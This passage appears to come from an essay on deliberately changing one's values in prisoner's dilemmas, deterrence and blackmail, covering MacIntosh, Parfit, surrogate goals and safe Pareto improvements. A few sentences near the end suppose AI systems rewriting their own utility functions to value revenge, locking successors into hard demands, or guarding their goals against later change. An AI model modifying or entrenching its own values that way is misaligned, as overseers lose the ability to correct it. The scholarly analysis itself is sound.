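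MacIntosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, asks whether a selfish player has reason to adopt either ranking without waiting for the other player to do so. She has no reason to adopt the other-regarding ranking, because it gets her 1 instead of 2 against a defector and 3 instead of 4 against a cooperator. Her change also gives a selfish opponent no reason to cooperate, because he gets 4 by defecting.

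She might try to keep her selfish ranking and add a stronger preference for *choosing* as an other-regarding person would, at least with people who share that preference. MacIntosh replies that a preference for cooperating when the other cooperates is already a preference for the outcome CC. If she puts this preference above her selfish ranking, CC comes both first and sixth, which is a contradiction, so she has to replace the selfish ranking rather than add to it.

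The assurance ranking is safer, because a player who has it will defect against a known defector and get 2. It also works well when the players can see each other's moves. The first to move can safely cooperate, because the other then gets their favourite outcome by cooperating too. One drawback is that an assurance player also cooperates with people who would have cooperated anyway, and so gets 3 instead of 4, which is a needless loss by the selfish standard.

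The more serious trouble comes when the players choose in secret. MacIntosh gives the four outcomes of the assurance ranking values of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and supposes that each player sees a 50% chance that the other will cooperate. Then

EU(cooperate) = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25

EU(defect) = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25

Each player most prefers that both cooperate, and each knows that the other does too, but neither has a reason to choose one act over the other. A player who thought the other was slightly more likely than not to cooperate would also cooperate. But the players' preferences don't support that belief, because the other player's choice depends on a similar guess.

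The exact tie comes from the even spacing of the four numbers. To see how much the spacing matters, take a version of the change that Panchekha, in *Moral Prisoners*, recommends, in which each prisoner adopts a distaste for being the only one to defect. Start from the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and suppose that this distaste takes g off the 4. If x is the chance that the other player cooperates, then

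EU(cooperate) = 3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x

EU(defect) = (4 − g)x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x − gx

Cooperating is better when gx is more than 1, so x must be above 1/g. With a distaste of 2, the player must think the other player is more likely than not to cooperate, as in MacIntosh's example. With a distaste of 4, any chance above 25% is enough, so two players who each started from an even chance would both cooperate.

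A strong enough distaste therefore makes the problem much less severe but can't eliminate it. However large g is, a player who is certain the other will defect does better by defecting. If both players are certain of this, both defect, and both are right about the other.

### The circularity problem

The philosopher Richmond Campbell called this kind of difficulty the circularity problem. In its simplest form, each player prefers to cooperate if and only if the other prefers to cooperate. To find out what the first player prefers, we have to know what the second prefers, which depends on what the first prefers.

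MacIntosh notes that the circularity can appear in three places. The players' preferences may be defined in terms of each other, as they are here. Each player may have reason to change only if the other changes first. Or the preferences may be definite, as in the assurance ranking, but give neither player a reason to act until that player knows what the other will do.

He proposes a ranking designed to avoid all three. From most to least preferred, the player wants to:

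1. defect against anyone known to have defected or to be likely to, and against anyone who cooperates unconditionally or defects unconditionally
2. have both players cooperate
3. cooperate with people who choose as if 1 and 2 were their own top two preferences, unless they have defected or are likely to
4. defect while a person of that kind cooperates
5. cooperate while the other player defects

Suppose that Ann and Ben both know that they share this ranking, and that they must choose in secret. Ann's strongest preference gives her no reason to defect, because Ben doesn't cooperate or defect unconditionally and she has no evidence that he is about to defect. Cooperating would satisfy her third preference, and the best she could get by defecting is her fourth, so she has sufficient reason to cooperate even before guessing what Ben will do. She then notices that Ben can reason the same way,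 so he will probably cooperate too, which would also satisfy her second preference.

The third preference avoids the circularity because it refers to Ben's top two preferences, and neither of those refers back to what Ann prefers. Ann's preferences are also complete from the moment she adopts them. She already wants it to be the case that she cooperates if Ben is the right kind of person and defects if he isn't, so she only has to find out whether he is. She doesn't have a rule for starting to want to cooperate if he turns out to want joint cooperation.

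She also doesn't have to wait for Ben to change before she does. The next table shows how well she would do with each ranking, measured by her original selfish payoffs, if the players can read each other's preferences but can't see each other's moves.

| Ann's ranking | Against a committed defector | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against someone with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 2 | 4 | 2 |
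| **Other-regarding** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Assurance** | 2 | 3 | No definite answer |
| **MacIntosh's** | 2 | 4 | 3 |

An agent with MacIntosh's ranking does at least as well as a selfish agent against all three opponents and better against one. Adopting the ranking is therefore a clear improvement by the test that a change of values should serve the agent's original values.

This ranking doesn't completely remove the circularity, because mutual defection can still be self-fulfilling. Ann's strongest preference is to defect against anyone who is likely to defect. If she and Ben each became convinced that the other would defect, both would defect, and both would be right. MacIntosh included this preference to protect people against opponents who make mistakes, and without it they would be easier to exploit. He has still changed the default, since Ann and Ben will cooperate unless they have some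 reason for suspicion, while two people with assurance preferences need some reason to trust each other first.

The third preference also has a small gap, because it covers anyone who shares Ann's top two preferences, including a person who doesn't share the third and so lacks her reason to cooperate in secret. Requiring Ben to share the third preference too would close the gap, but it would also make that preference refer to itself.

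These new values may not amount to morality. In the second of his 1991 papers on the dilemma, MacIntosh says that his agents come to do the right thing for its own sake, unlike people who behave well only because they fear punishment. Yet their first preference is to defect against a group that includes unconditional cooperators, people who would have cooperated with them whatever they did. This is because he judges new values only by how well having them would serve the old ones. Unconditional cooperators don't respond to Ann's change, so she gains nothing from being fair to them. MacIntosh (1998), in *Categorically Rational Preferences and the Structure of Morality*, later argued that if all agents began with rationally permissible preferences, they would never acquire immoral ones. Ann might then have nobody to exploit, but in the actual world someone who wanted to treat unconditional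 cooperators decently would need another reason to do so.

### Whether others can see the change

Ann and Ben can read each other's preferences perfectly, but most people can't. Panchekha points out that changing one's values doesn't help if the other prisoner doesn't know about it, because each may then defect, believing the other is still selfish. Each also has an incentive to falsely announce a change, so that the other cooperates, and then defect.

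We can work out how reliable the players' judgement has to be. Suppose that people meet at random and play once, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A share r of them have changed their values so that they cooperate with anyone they think has changed too, and the rest always defect. When two changed people meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a changed person meets a defector, the defector fools them with probability q, in which case the changed person gets 1 and the defector gets 4.

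A changed person can expect

r × [3p + 2(1 − p)] + (1 − r) × [1q + 2(1 − q)] = 2 + rp − (1 − r)q

The middle term on the right is the gain from successful cooperation, and the last is the loss from being fooled. A defector gets 2 from other defectors and sometimes gets 4 from a changed person, so a defector can expect

r × [4q + 2(1 − q)] + (1 − r) × 2 = 2 + 2rq

Changing pays if the first total is larger than the second:

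rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq

rp > (1 + r)q

p/q > (1 + r)/r

If half the population has changed, the right-hand side is 1.5/0.5, or 3. To do better than defectors, people who have changed must then be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be exploited by a defector. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the ratio is 4.5, and the expected payoff is 2.35 for a changed person and 2.2 for a defector. If q rises to 0.4, the ratio falls to 2.25 and the defector does better, with 2.4 to the changed person's 2.25.

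| Share of people who have changed | Ratio that p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 101 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 100% | 2 |

The requirement is hardest to meet when few people have changed, because an early changer meets many defectors and few people to cooperate with. If p/q is 4.5, a person benefits from changing only once about 29% of the population has changed. Below that level, each selfish person has good reason to stay selfish, even though they would all do better if everyone changed. MacIntosh's claim that a player has nothing to lose by changing first holds only if q is zero.

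Even when everybody else has changed, p must be more than twice q. Nobody is left to fool the newcomer, but a person who stays selfish can still fool the others and gains 2 each time it works.

Caution can help those who have changed. Suppose they start to demand better evidence before they cooperate, and this lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5 and q from 0.4 to 0.1. They lose nearly half of their earlier chances to cooperate, but the ratio p/q rises from 2.25 to 5, which is enough to make changing worthwhile if half the population has changed. People can also do better than the formula suggests if they can choose whom to deal with, because the formula assumes random meetings, which make a rare type of partner hard to find.

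The same arithmetic applies to the constrained maximisers in Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1986), who keep their old preferences but don't act on them with the right partners. A partner has no more reason to respond to a disposition they can't see than to a hidden preference.

### What evolution would favour

Helpful preferences can also spread without anyone adopting them on purpose, if people with higher payoffs have more children or more imitators. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to model this, which they called indirect evolution. People in the model choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but those preferences spread according to material payoffs, which may be quite different from what the people care about. Güth's *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995) uses the model to explain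 why people retaliate when it is too late to prevent the damage. He found that mutants with an incentive to reciprocate are more successful.

Whether cooperative values spread in a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether people can see each other's values. Suppose that everyone is selfish and gets 2, and a few mutants appear who cooperate only with their own type. If everyone can identify the mutants, the mutants get 2 from the selfish majority and 3 from each other, so they spread. If nobody can identify them, a mutant has no way to cooperate only with other mutants. Anyone who cooperates gets 1 less than they would by defecting, whoever the other player is, so selfish players do better.

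Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved much more general results in 2007. If people can observe one another's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, which rules out mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. If they can't, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could get a higher material payoff by changing only their own act. The only Nash equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

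Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that an inefficient equilibrium can become unstable even if people very rarely see each other's preferences, so the transition between these two cases need not be gradual. Their result assumes a signal that fully reveals the other person's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, every equilibrium in which each player would lose by switching strategies is stable, however often people receive the signal.

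The recognition formula comes from a much simpler model, but it gives the same pattern and helps to explain it. With a rare but perfect signal, p is tiny and q is zero. Mutants nearly always defect, like everyone else, but they gain on the few occasions when they recognise each other, and they never lose. With a frequent but almost worthless signal, p and q are nearly equal, so their ratio is close to 1, but it must be above 2 for changing to pay in any population. Rarely being wrong about other people's motives therefore matters more than seeing them often.

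In 2001 the economist Larry Samuelson argued that researchers in this area should explain why people can observe each other's preferences, instead of assuming it, because their models depend heavily on whether people can. The explanation can't just be that honest people benefit from being recognised, because dishonest people benefit from passing as honest. If a friendly smile were enough to win cooperation, defectors would learn to smile, q would rise, and the smile would stop being useful.

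Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, suggests a better candidate. Blushing when one lies is embarrassing at the time, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other. Frank develops a model in which people's tastes are selected for their ability to solve problems like this, which require people to bind themselves to do something that will later look unattractive. The resulting tastes are very different from those economists usually assume.

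A blush is good evidence because people can't easily produce or suppress it at will. People may also be unable to change their values just because they see that doing so would benefit them. If they could do that easily, they might find it just as easy to fake the signs of a change. Someone who has spent years becoming trustworthy has given up a lot to do so, but is probably also easier to tell apart from a fraud.

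Signs like this are unlikely to eliminate defectors. When almost everyone is trustworthy, people have little reason to watch each other closely. Suppose they become less vigilant and q falls to 0.5 while p stays at 0.9. The ratio is then 1.8, and a defector in a population of trusting people expects a payoff of 3, while the trusting people expect 2.9. The number of defectors would then grow until it was worth watching for them again.

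### Many people at once

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, doubts that true two-person prisoner's dilemmas are common. When two people or two countries deal with each other repeatedly, what one does now may affect what the other does later, so defecting may not be better. An arms race, for example, may not be a true dilemma, because each side can usually see which weapons the other has deployed and respond. But Parfit thinks many-person dilemmas are very common, because one person's act is unlikely to affect what most others in a large group do. Each commuter gets to work faster by car, but if they all drive, they all go slower than if they had all taken the bus. When the sea is overfished, each fisherman may do better by trying to catch more, but they all do worse if everyone does.

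The most common type is what Parfit calls a Contributor's Dilemma, where people can contribute to something that benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute. For example, each member of a group of 100 can give 10 to a common project, and each gift benefits every member, including the giver, by 0.3. A person who gives loses 10 and gets back 0.3 from their own gift, so giving leaves them 9.7 worse off whatever the others do. But if everyone gives, each person gets back 100 × 0.3 = 30 and is 20 better off than if no one gives.

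Parfit divides the possible solutions into two political ones, which change people's situation, and three psychological ones, which change the people themselves.

| | What changes | How it might work in the group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Political** | Not giving becomes impossible | A tax takes 10 from everyone |
| **Political** | Giving becomes better for each person | Anyone who doesn't give has to pay a fine of 12 |
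| **Psychological** | The person changes so that giving is now better for them, and gives for that reason | They would feel guilty if they kept the money, and the guilt would be worse than losing 9.7 |
| **Psychological** | The person becomes willing to give in any case, and happens not to lose by it | They give out of duty, and enjoy it enough to make up for the 9.7 |
| **Psychological** | The person becomes willing to give in any case, and still loses by it | They give out of duty and are 9.7 worse off |

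In the first four cases the dilemma disappears, because giving is no longer worse for the individual. In the last case, people get the benefits of cooperation, but giving is still worse for each of them than not giving.

A tax seems the obvious answer for this group, and Parfit agrees that many Contributor's Dilemmas call for one. Each member would be better off even if running the scheme cost them another 19. But Parfit says that a state can't easily catch and fine people who fail to help strangers, and that rewarding those who do help might cost more than it was worth. It would be much better if people became willing to help. Other political solutions work but hurt people. Parfit's example is fines for having too many children, which hurt the children as well as the parents.

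People also have to bring about political solutions. Suppose that campaigning for the tax leaves a person 5 worse off and raises the chance of getting it by one percentage point. That increase is worth 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 to the campaigner, so a selfish person won't campaign, although it is worth 20 to the whole group. Parfit calls this a second-order Contributor's Dilemma. It matters less in a democracy that works well, where people may only need to understand the problem and vote. Where there is no government, or where a ruling group opposes the solution, people may never achieve it unless some of them are willing to do their share at a loss. Better motives may therefore be necessary even when a law would be the best solution.

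Parfit discusses four motives that would help people cooperate. One is trustworthiness, which lets each person promise to give on condition that everyone else makes the same promise. Each of the 100 members then chooses between signing this agreement, which gains them 20 if the others sign, and refusing, which leaves everyone with nothing. But a single refusal would wreck the agreement, and in a large group somebody will probably refuse. If the agreement needs only 90 signatures, each person would rather be one of the ten who don't sign, because they would get 27 while the signers got 17.

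A reluctance to free-ride solves that problem, since people with this motive don't want to be among the ten. But it only works if they have some assurance that many others will give, and the motive can't provide that assurance. Sen's assurance ranking has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

The other two motives don't depend on such assurance. A Kantian does only what they could rationally will everyone to do, and no one could rationally will that no one gives. An altruist gives because the gift benefits others. In the group of 100, a gift costs the giver 9.7 and brings the other 99 members a total of 29.7, so someone who cares about each of them roughly a third as much as about themselves has reason to give, whatever the rest do. Parfit's phrase "sufficient altruism" fits, since this is much less than impartial concern for everyone.

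These motives would solve the problem if everyone had them. Would a selfish member have reason, by their selfish values, to acquire one of them alone? If the change leads k other people to give who otherwise wouldn't have, the person gains 0.3 for each of those gifts and for their own, and pays 10:

gain from changing = 0.3 × (k + 1) − 10

With 32 followers this comes to −0.1, and with 33 to 0.2. So the change is worthwhile only if it leads at least 33 others to give, about a third of the group. With two players, Ann needed to influence only Ben. In a group of 100, and even more so in a city, hardly anyone will notice that one person's values have changed, and those who do will have little reason to follow. The argument for changing one's values unilaterally therefore becomes much weaker as the group grows.

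If everyone changes together, each member ends up 20 better off by their original selfish standard, so each would have reason to vote for all of them to change. But each would be 29.7 better off as the only one who didn't change. The change therefore faces the same dilemma as the gifts unless it reaches everyone at once or depends on everyone taking part. Shared upbringing comes closest to a collective change in practice, because children usually acquire a conscience without first checking whether others have. This seems the best case for Sen's view that people should encourage moral preferences in each other, even though a selfish individual may have no reason to adopt them alone.

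Most people are not entirely selfish to begin with, and this greatly reduces the number of followers needed to justify becoming more altruistic. Suppose that a member already cares about each of the others a fifth as much as she cares about herself. She still won't give, because by her present values a gift is worth −9.7 + 0.2 × 29.7 = −3.76. Now suppose she could become altruistic enough to give, and that one other person would follow her example. That person's gift brings her 0.3. It also brings the other 98 members 29.4 in total and leaves the follower 9.7 worse off, a net gain of 19.7 to people other than her. By her present values, the follower's gift is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.2 × 19.7 = 4.24, which is more than the 3.76 she loses by giving. One follower is enough to justify the change for her, whereas a purely selfish person would need 33.

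## Changing values to make threats and to withstand them

A player in a prisoner's dilemma can gain by visibly coming to want something decent, but in the deterrence dilemma the useful new desire is a terrible one. The nuclear power N wants as little harm as possible, and wanting revenge may be the best way to achieve that. People who are threatened might also do better with different values.

### When a taste for retaliation pays

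MacIntosh's remedy is for N to come to prefer retaliation against attackers whom that preference could have deterred. Whether this serves N's original aim depends on four numbers. Let a₀ be the chance of an attack if N keeps its values, and a₁ the chance if it changes them. Let H be the harm an attack does and R the further harm that retaliation does. Then

expected harm without the change = a₀ × H

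expected harm with the change = a₁ × (H + R)

and the change pays if

a₀ × H > a₁ × (H + R)

Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation another 150 million. If the new preference cuts the chance of an attack from 20% to 2%, expected deaths fall from 20 million to 5 million. The change would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of an attack to anything below 8%.

Dividing both sides by a₀ × (H + R) gives a₁/a₀ < H/(H + R). In the example, H/(H + R) is 0.4, so the preference must remove more than 60% of the risk, whatever the initial risk. The requirement gets much stricter as retaliation gets worse. If retaliation would kill the entire human race, about 8 billion people, the preference must remove almost 99% of the risk.

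A defender who wants to retaliate might also do so after a false alarm, and at that scale the risk matters. Suppose the preference cuts the chance of an attack from 20% to 0.1%, which brings expected deaths down from 20 million to about 8 million. If the chance of retaliating after a false alarm is more than about 0.15%, adopting the preference does more harm than good.

Sparing attackers whom nothing could have deterred reduces the expected harm further. In the first example, suppose that these attackers account for 1.5 percentage points of the remaining 2% risk. If N spares them, expected deaths are 1.5% of 100 million plus 0.5% of 250 million, or 2.75 million instead of 5 million.

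N then has to tell the two kinds of attacker apart. An attack doesn't prove that the attacker was undeterrable, since deterrence only lowers the chance of an attack. MacIntosh also assumes that enemies can't choose which kind they are, but real enemies might be able to. If N is known to spare undeterrable attackers, an enemy has a reason to become or appear undeterrable before attacking. An exemption that is easy to exploit could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents.

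### Moral objections to becoming a retaliator

David Lewis and Kavka both considered and rejected the idea that a rational defender would come to prefer retaliation. Kavka complained that the defender would be corrupting itself, and he raised a further moral difficulty using three principles that many people accept: it is wrong to intend a wrong act, an act is right if a good person would do it, and one should never make oneself less virtuous. These principles seem to conflict in the deterrence dilemma. If a good person would try to save lives by forming the intention to retaliate, then forming it is right by the second principle and wrong by the first. Kavka concluded that our ways of judging people, intentions and actions don't fit together.

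MacIntosh replies, as he did to the charge of corruption, that a defender who cared most about these principles would refuse the change in values and accept the higher risk of attack. He notes that Lewis made a similar point in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). A defender who tried to give top priority to both the principles and the reduction of harm would have inconsistent preferences, because minimizing harm would require acquiring a preference that the principles forbid, so it has to rank them. In the first example, a defender who ranks its own virtue above reducing harm accepts 15 million more expected deaths to keep that virtue.

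That is a strong argument for acquiring the preference, but a weaker one for thinking the retaliation itself would be justified. MacIntosh suggests that retaliating might be more than harming people, because the defender would be acting on a value it had been morally obliged to acquire. But suppose someone can save a city only by taking a drug that may later make them violent. They may be right to take it, but any violence that followed would still be wrong.

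The inequality also counts all deaths equally, adding the civilians N would kill to those the enemy would kill and favouring the policy with the lower total. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill innocent people even to prevent more deaths will reject this test. MacIntosh's argument shows what follows for an agent whose only relevant aim is to minimise harm, but not that a good agent would have only that aim.

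### Promises, demands and reputation

A program that can rewrite its own code and show the result to others could make such changes more easily than a government can. Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an AI system might change its utility function to value revenge even when taking it would harm the system itself, and show this change to an opponent.

The same method works for promises. Suppose an AI system would gain 10 from a partner's help and offers to give the partner 3 afterwards. Once it has the help, giving up the 3 is a pure loss, so a partner who understands its values won't believe the offer. If the system visibly acquires a dislike of breaking promises that outweighs the loss of 3, the partner will help, and the system ends up 7 better off by its old values.

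People often solve this problem by building a reputation, but reputation is less useful when agents can rewrite their own values. An agent that has just broken a promise can make itself value keeping promises before its next deal, so it has less to lose by cheating. Potential partners may start asking for proof that an agent has this value, and may assume that an agent that refuses lacks it.

But an agent can do worse by making itself completely honest. Suppose a firm's finances are equally likely to be strong or weak. Its supplier will trade normally with a strong firm, impose terms that cost a weak firm 10, and charge an extra 3 if it can't tell which kind it is dealing with. If the firm can lie, the supplier can't rely on what it says about its finances, so the firm always loses 3. If the firm can't lie, it will say its finances are strong whenever they are, so its silence will reveal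 that they are weak. It then loses 10 half the time, an average of 5. The firm would do better with a narrower change that made it keep its promises but left it able to lie about its finances.

A preference for hard bargaining can also benefit an agent. If a more flexible partner can see that the agent would rather get nothing than accept less than 60% of some resource, the partner will settle for 40%. But both sides can do this. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60%. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either finds out, and then no agreement is possible.

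### Three ways to respond to blackmail

Suppose a woman owns a painting that she values at 50 units of money. A blackmailer demands 24 units and will burn the painting if she refuses, which would cost the blackmailer 2. Given her present values, she should pay, since losing 24 is better than losing 50. Could she have avoided this by having different values?

She could stop caring about the painting. Blackmailers would then have no reason to threaten it, so it might be safer, but she would also have no reason to fix the leaking roof above it. She could instead stop minding only its destruction by blackmailers, and she would still fix the roof. But blackmailers could then threaten her house or her family, and to be safe she would have to become indifferent to losing any of these too.

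She could come to hate giving in. This works like the preference for retaliation, since she becomes willing to accept a larger loss so that others won't put her in that position. If she used to face a threat with probability t₀ and always paid a sum D, and she now faces one with probability t₁ and loses something worth L by refusing, the change pays if

t₀ × D > t₁ × L

With t₀ at 50%, her expected loss from paying is 12. Refusing is better if it reduces the chance of a threat below 24%. At 10%, her expected loss from refusing is 5. This assumes that blackmailers always carry out their threats. If they sometimes back down, refusing is even better.

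Blackmailers can also change their own values. A blackmailer who has come to enjoy punishing refusals won't be deterred by the downsides of burning a painting. If the painting's owner hates giving in, the owner will refuse and the blackmailer will burn it. Baumann gives a related warning in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Measures that make threats less profitable give threateners a reason to punish people for adopting them, by harming what those people care about now. Baumann doesn't consider this decisive and thinks a firm commitment not to give in may still prove valuable.

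An aversion to giving in to threats also requires a definition of a threat, because an owner who hated every unwelcome demand might refuse to pay a fair price for insurance. Baumann thinks it is quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade.

Finally, the blackmailer might demand a change of values instead of money. Suppose he will burn the painting unless the owner comes to care about his football club as much as she cares about art. If she would lose less than 50 by her present values, MacIntosh's argument seems to imply that she must agree. The defeated military system that Omohundro mentioned, which would rather accept new utilities than be destroyed, is in much the same position.

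### Whether yielding invites more pressure

If people know that the owner will give in to blackmail, more of them may try it. Paying one blackmailer costs her 24 and refusing costs her 50, so paying is better if there is only one threat. But if paying would attract two more blackmailers and refusing would attract none, paying all three would cost her 72, which is more than the 50 she would lose by refusing the first.

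Yielding to a demand for new values is also dangerous because the person will face the next demand with different values. Suppose she now cares equally about art and the football club. A second blackmailer threatens to ruin the club unless she comes to hate art. By her new values, hating art may be better than losing the club, so she agrees and ends up burning the painting herself. As with Gandhi's pills, each step made sense to the person who took it. She could have protected herself by acquiring, along with her love of football, a strong aversion to any later change that her original values would oppose. But the more she protects her old values in this way, the less the first blackmailer may trust her new ones.

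The result of MacIntosh's test depends on when an agent applies it. Once someone has threatened her, and if no other threats will follow, her present values favour giving in. Before anyone has threatened her, the same values may favour being someone who won't give in, because then the threat might never come. If she can change her values in advance and let people know, she should usually do so. This doesn't help against people who would carry out their threats whatever her values were, and she may do better to yield to them.

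Rewards differ from threats because, if people learn that the collector will change his desires in return for marbles, he will get more offers of marbles, which is good by his present values. An offer makes the agent better off than it would have been if nobody had known that its values could change, while a threat makes it worse off. An agent that can tell the two apart can therefore change its values in response to offers but not threats.

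### How a surrogate goal works

All these defences try to reduce the number of threats or the temptation to give in. A surrogate goal instead makes threats less harmful when someone carries them out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it and published the first account in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

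Baumann's example is an agent who comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Nobody has any other reason to make one. The owner of the painting could use this goal as follows:

1. She comes to mind the making of such a sphere as much as she minds losing the painting, so that each is a loss of 50 to her.
2. She makes sure that potential blackmailers know this.
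3. A blackmailer who can make a sphere for 2 now threatens to do that instead of burning the painting.
4. She responds just as she would have responded to the old threat.
5. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the world contains a useless sphere and the painting is unharmed.

Suppose he always carries out his threat if she refuses to pay, and she refuses 20% of the time, perhaps because she sometimes thinks he is bluffing.

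| | She pays (80%) | She refuses (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat to the painting, by her original values** | −24 | −50 | −29.2 |
| **Threat to make a sphere, by her new values** | −24 | −50 | −29.2 |
| **Threat to make a sphere, by her original values** | −24 | 0 | −19.2 |
| **Either threat, for the blackmailer** | 24 | −2 | 18.8 |

She gains 10 by her original values, and the blackmailer loses nothing. Her gain is 50 times the chance that she refuses, so it can't be negative. She still loses money to blackmail. Baumann presents the idea as a remedy only for threats that are carried out, and one that people can combine with other defences.

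The blackmailer is indifferent between the two threats in this example, so might still threaten the painting. One solution is to make the sphere a slightly more effective threat. Another is for her to become slightly less willing to give in to threats against the painting, though this could hurt her if a blackmailer hasn't heard about the sphere.

### How much the new goal should matter

If preventing the sphere were worth only 5 to her, she would never pay 24 to prevent it, and blackmailers would go back to threatening the painting. If preventing it were worth much more to her than protecting the painting, they could charge her more.

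*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) measures this second effect with a standard model of bargaining, the Nash solution. It selects the payment that maximises the product of what the two sides gain by settling. If a threat would cost the target T and the threatener C, and a fraction α reflects how credible it is, a payment of R leaves the target αT − R better off than if they failed to agree, and the threatener αC + R better off. The product of these is greatest when they are equal, which gives

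R = α × (T − C) / 2

With a fully credible threat, a T of 50 and a C of 2, the payment is 24. If she minded the sphere more, so that T was 60, the payment would be 29. It would also rise if the sphere took fewer resources to produce, which would lower C.

Even so, the plan may leave her in a somewhat worse position. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that each side knows things the other doesn't. For instance, the owner may not know how much it would cost a particular blackmailer to make a sphere. If it would cost him more than she thinks, he will still threaten the painting. She can allow for this by making the sphere a more attractive target, but then she pays more whenever the plan works.

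Suppose that a sphere she minds by 50 attracts half of all threats, and one she minds by 60 attracts 90% of them. By her original values, each threat that moves to the first sphere saves her 10, while each that moves to the second saves her only 6, because she pays 29 instead of 24 in four cases out of five. Averaged over all threats, she saves 5 per threat with the first sphere and 5.4 with the second, so the extra concern is slightly better for her.

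The surrogate goal should also not interfere with the owner's life when nobody is making threats. Platinum spheres of that exact size are so rare that minding them hardly affects her. Baumann suggests an even safer version, in which she minds only spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat. The new goal also shouldn't overlap with the old one. Someone afraid of being killed gains nothing by acquiring a general aversion to murder, since one death threat would target both goals. It also helps if she minds larger spheres more, because a blackmailer who wants to make a stronger threat can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening the painting.

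In a more ambitious version, the agent comes to dislike something that its original values would welcome, so that carrying out a threat does good by those original values. Baumann thinks this version is particularly fragile. The agent would have to be kept from preventing the good outcome when no one is threatening it.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) presents a theory that includes surrogate goals as a special case. In its setting, people send representatives to play a game for them, and could jointly tell the representatives to ignore some strategies and to value the outcomes differently from the people they represent. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if everyone does at least as well as before, however the representatives would have played.

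This matters because it is often unclear how a game will turn out. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both expect to win, neither will agree to decide the winner by tossing a coin. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how both drivers could gain without settling who would have won. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

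| | Original: other dares | Original: other swerves | Replacement: other dares | Replacement: other swerves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

In the replacement game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, after both have committed to carry out whatever their agreement specifies for each combination. To produce the new payoffs, they use an option the second player would never normally choose: conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they use a lottery between the crash and both swerving, which averages −2 each.

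Every payoff in the replacement game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. Since the unit and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they play both games the same way, each does at least as well in the replacement as in the original, and a clash gives each player −2 instead of −9.

The players in this example change what their choices lead to, but keep their values. In another method, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls "renegotiation", each side bargains as it otherwise would, but replaces a wasteful outcome with a better one if talks fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two parties who agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A surrogate goal differs from these methods because one side can adopt it alone,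 as long as the other side finds threatening that goal just as useful as threatening the original one.

### Credibility and incentives

A surrogate goal works only if the blackmailer believes in it. If the owner pretends to hate platinum spheres and the blackmailer realizes it, he will threaten the painting. He may also disbelieve her if she is sincere, but Baumann notes that she is then no worse off than before, because she still cares about the painting and responds to threats against it as she always did.

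Once she really hates the spheres, she would rather nobody knew, since someone who knew could threaten her with one. It is therefore easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. Observers also learn what people value mainly by watching what they do, and she does nothing about spheres in ordinary life because the new goal is not supposed to interfere with her other goals. She could spend some money campaigning against spheres, but that would be a waste by her original values. Baumann hopes that AI systems could avoid this trade-off if their designers made their goals open to inspection.

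Yudkowsky objected that the new values would not be stable. An agent that now hates spheres has as much reason to protect itself against sphere-makers as it once had to protect what it originally valued. It might adopt another surrogate goal, or try to get rid of its hatred of spheres. Baumann replied that the agent could also come to care about keeping its new values, though he admitted it isn't clear how to arrange this without ruling out changes that are useful for other reasons.

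The incentive to bargain harder is a more serious problem. A carried-out threat against the surrogate does no harm by the owner's original values, so before she changes her values she may be tempted to make her future self refuse more often as well. But if she refused 30% of the time instead of 20%, the blackmailer would average 16.2 from threatening to make a sphere. He could still get 18.8 by threatening the painting if she responded to that threat as before, so he would go back to it. The plan works only if the new goal leaves her responses unchanged.

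The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that an agent should adopt a surrogate goal before deciding how hard to bargain. An owner who already hates spheres has a real stake in the outcome, so they won't want to provoke a blackmailer into making one. This is an advantage of changing one's values over only promising to act as if one had. The problem remains, however, because someone who expects to adopt a surrogate goal next year may make tougher commitments this year.

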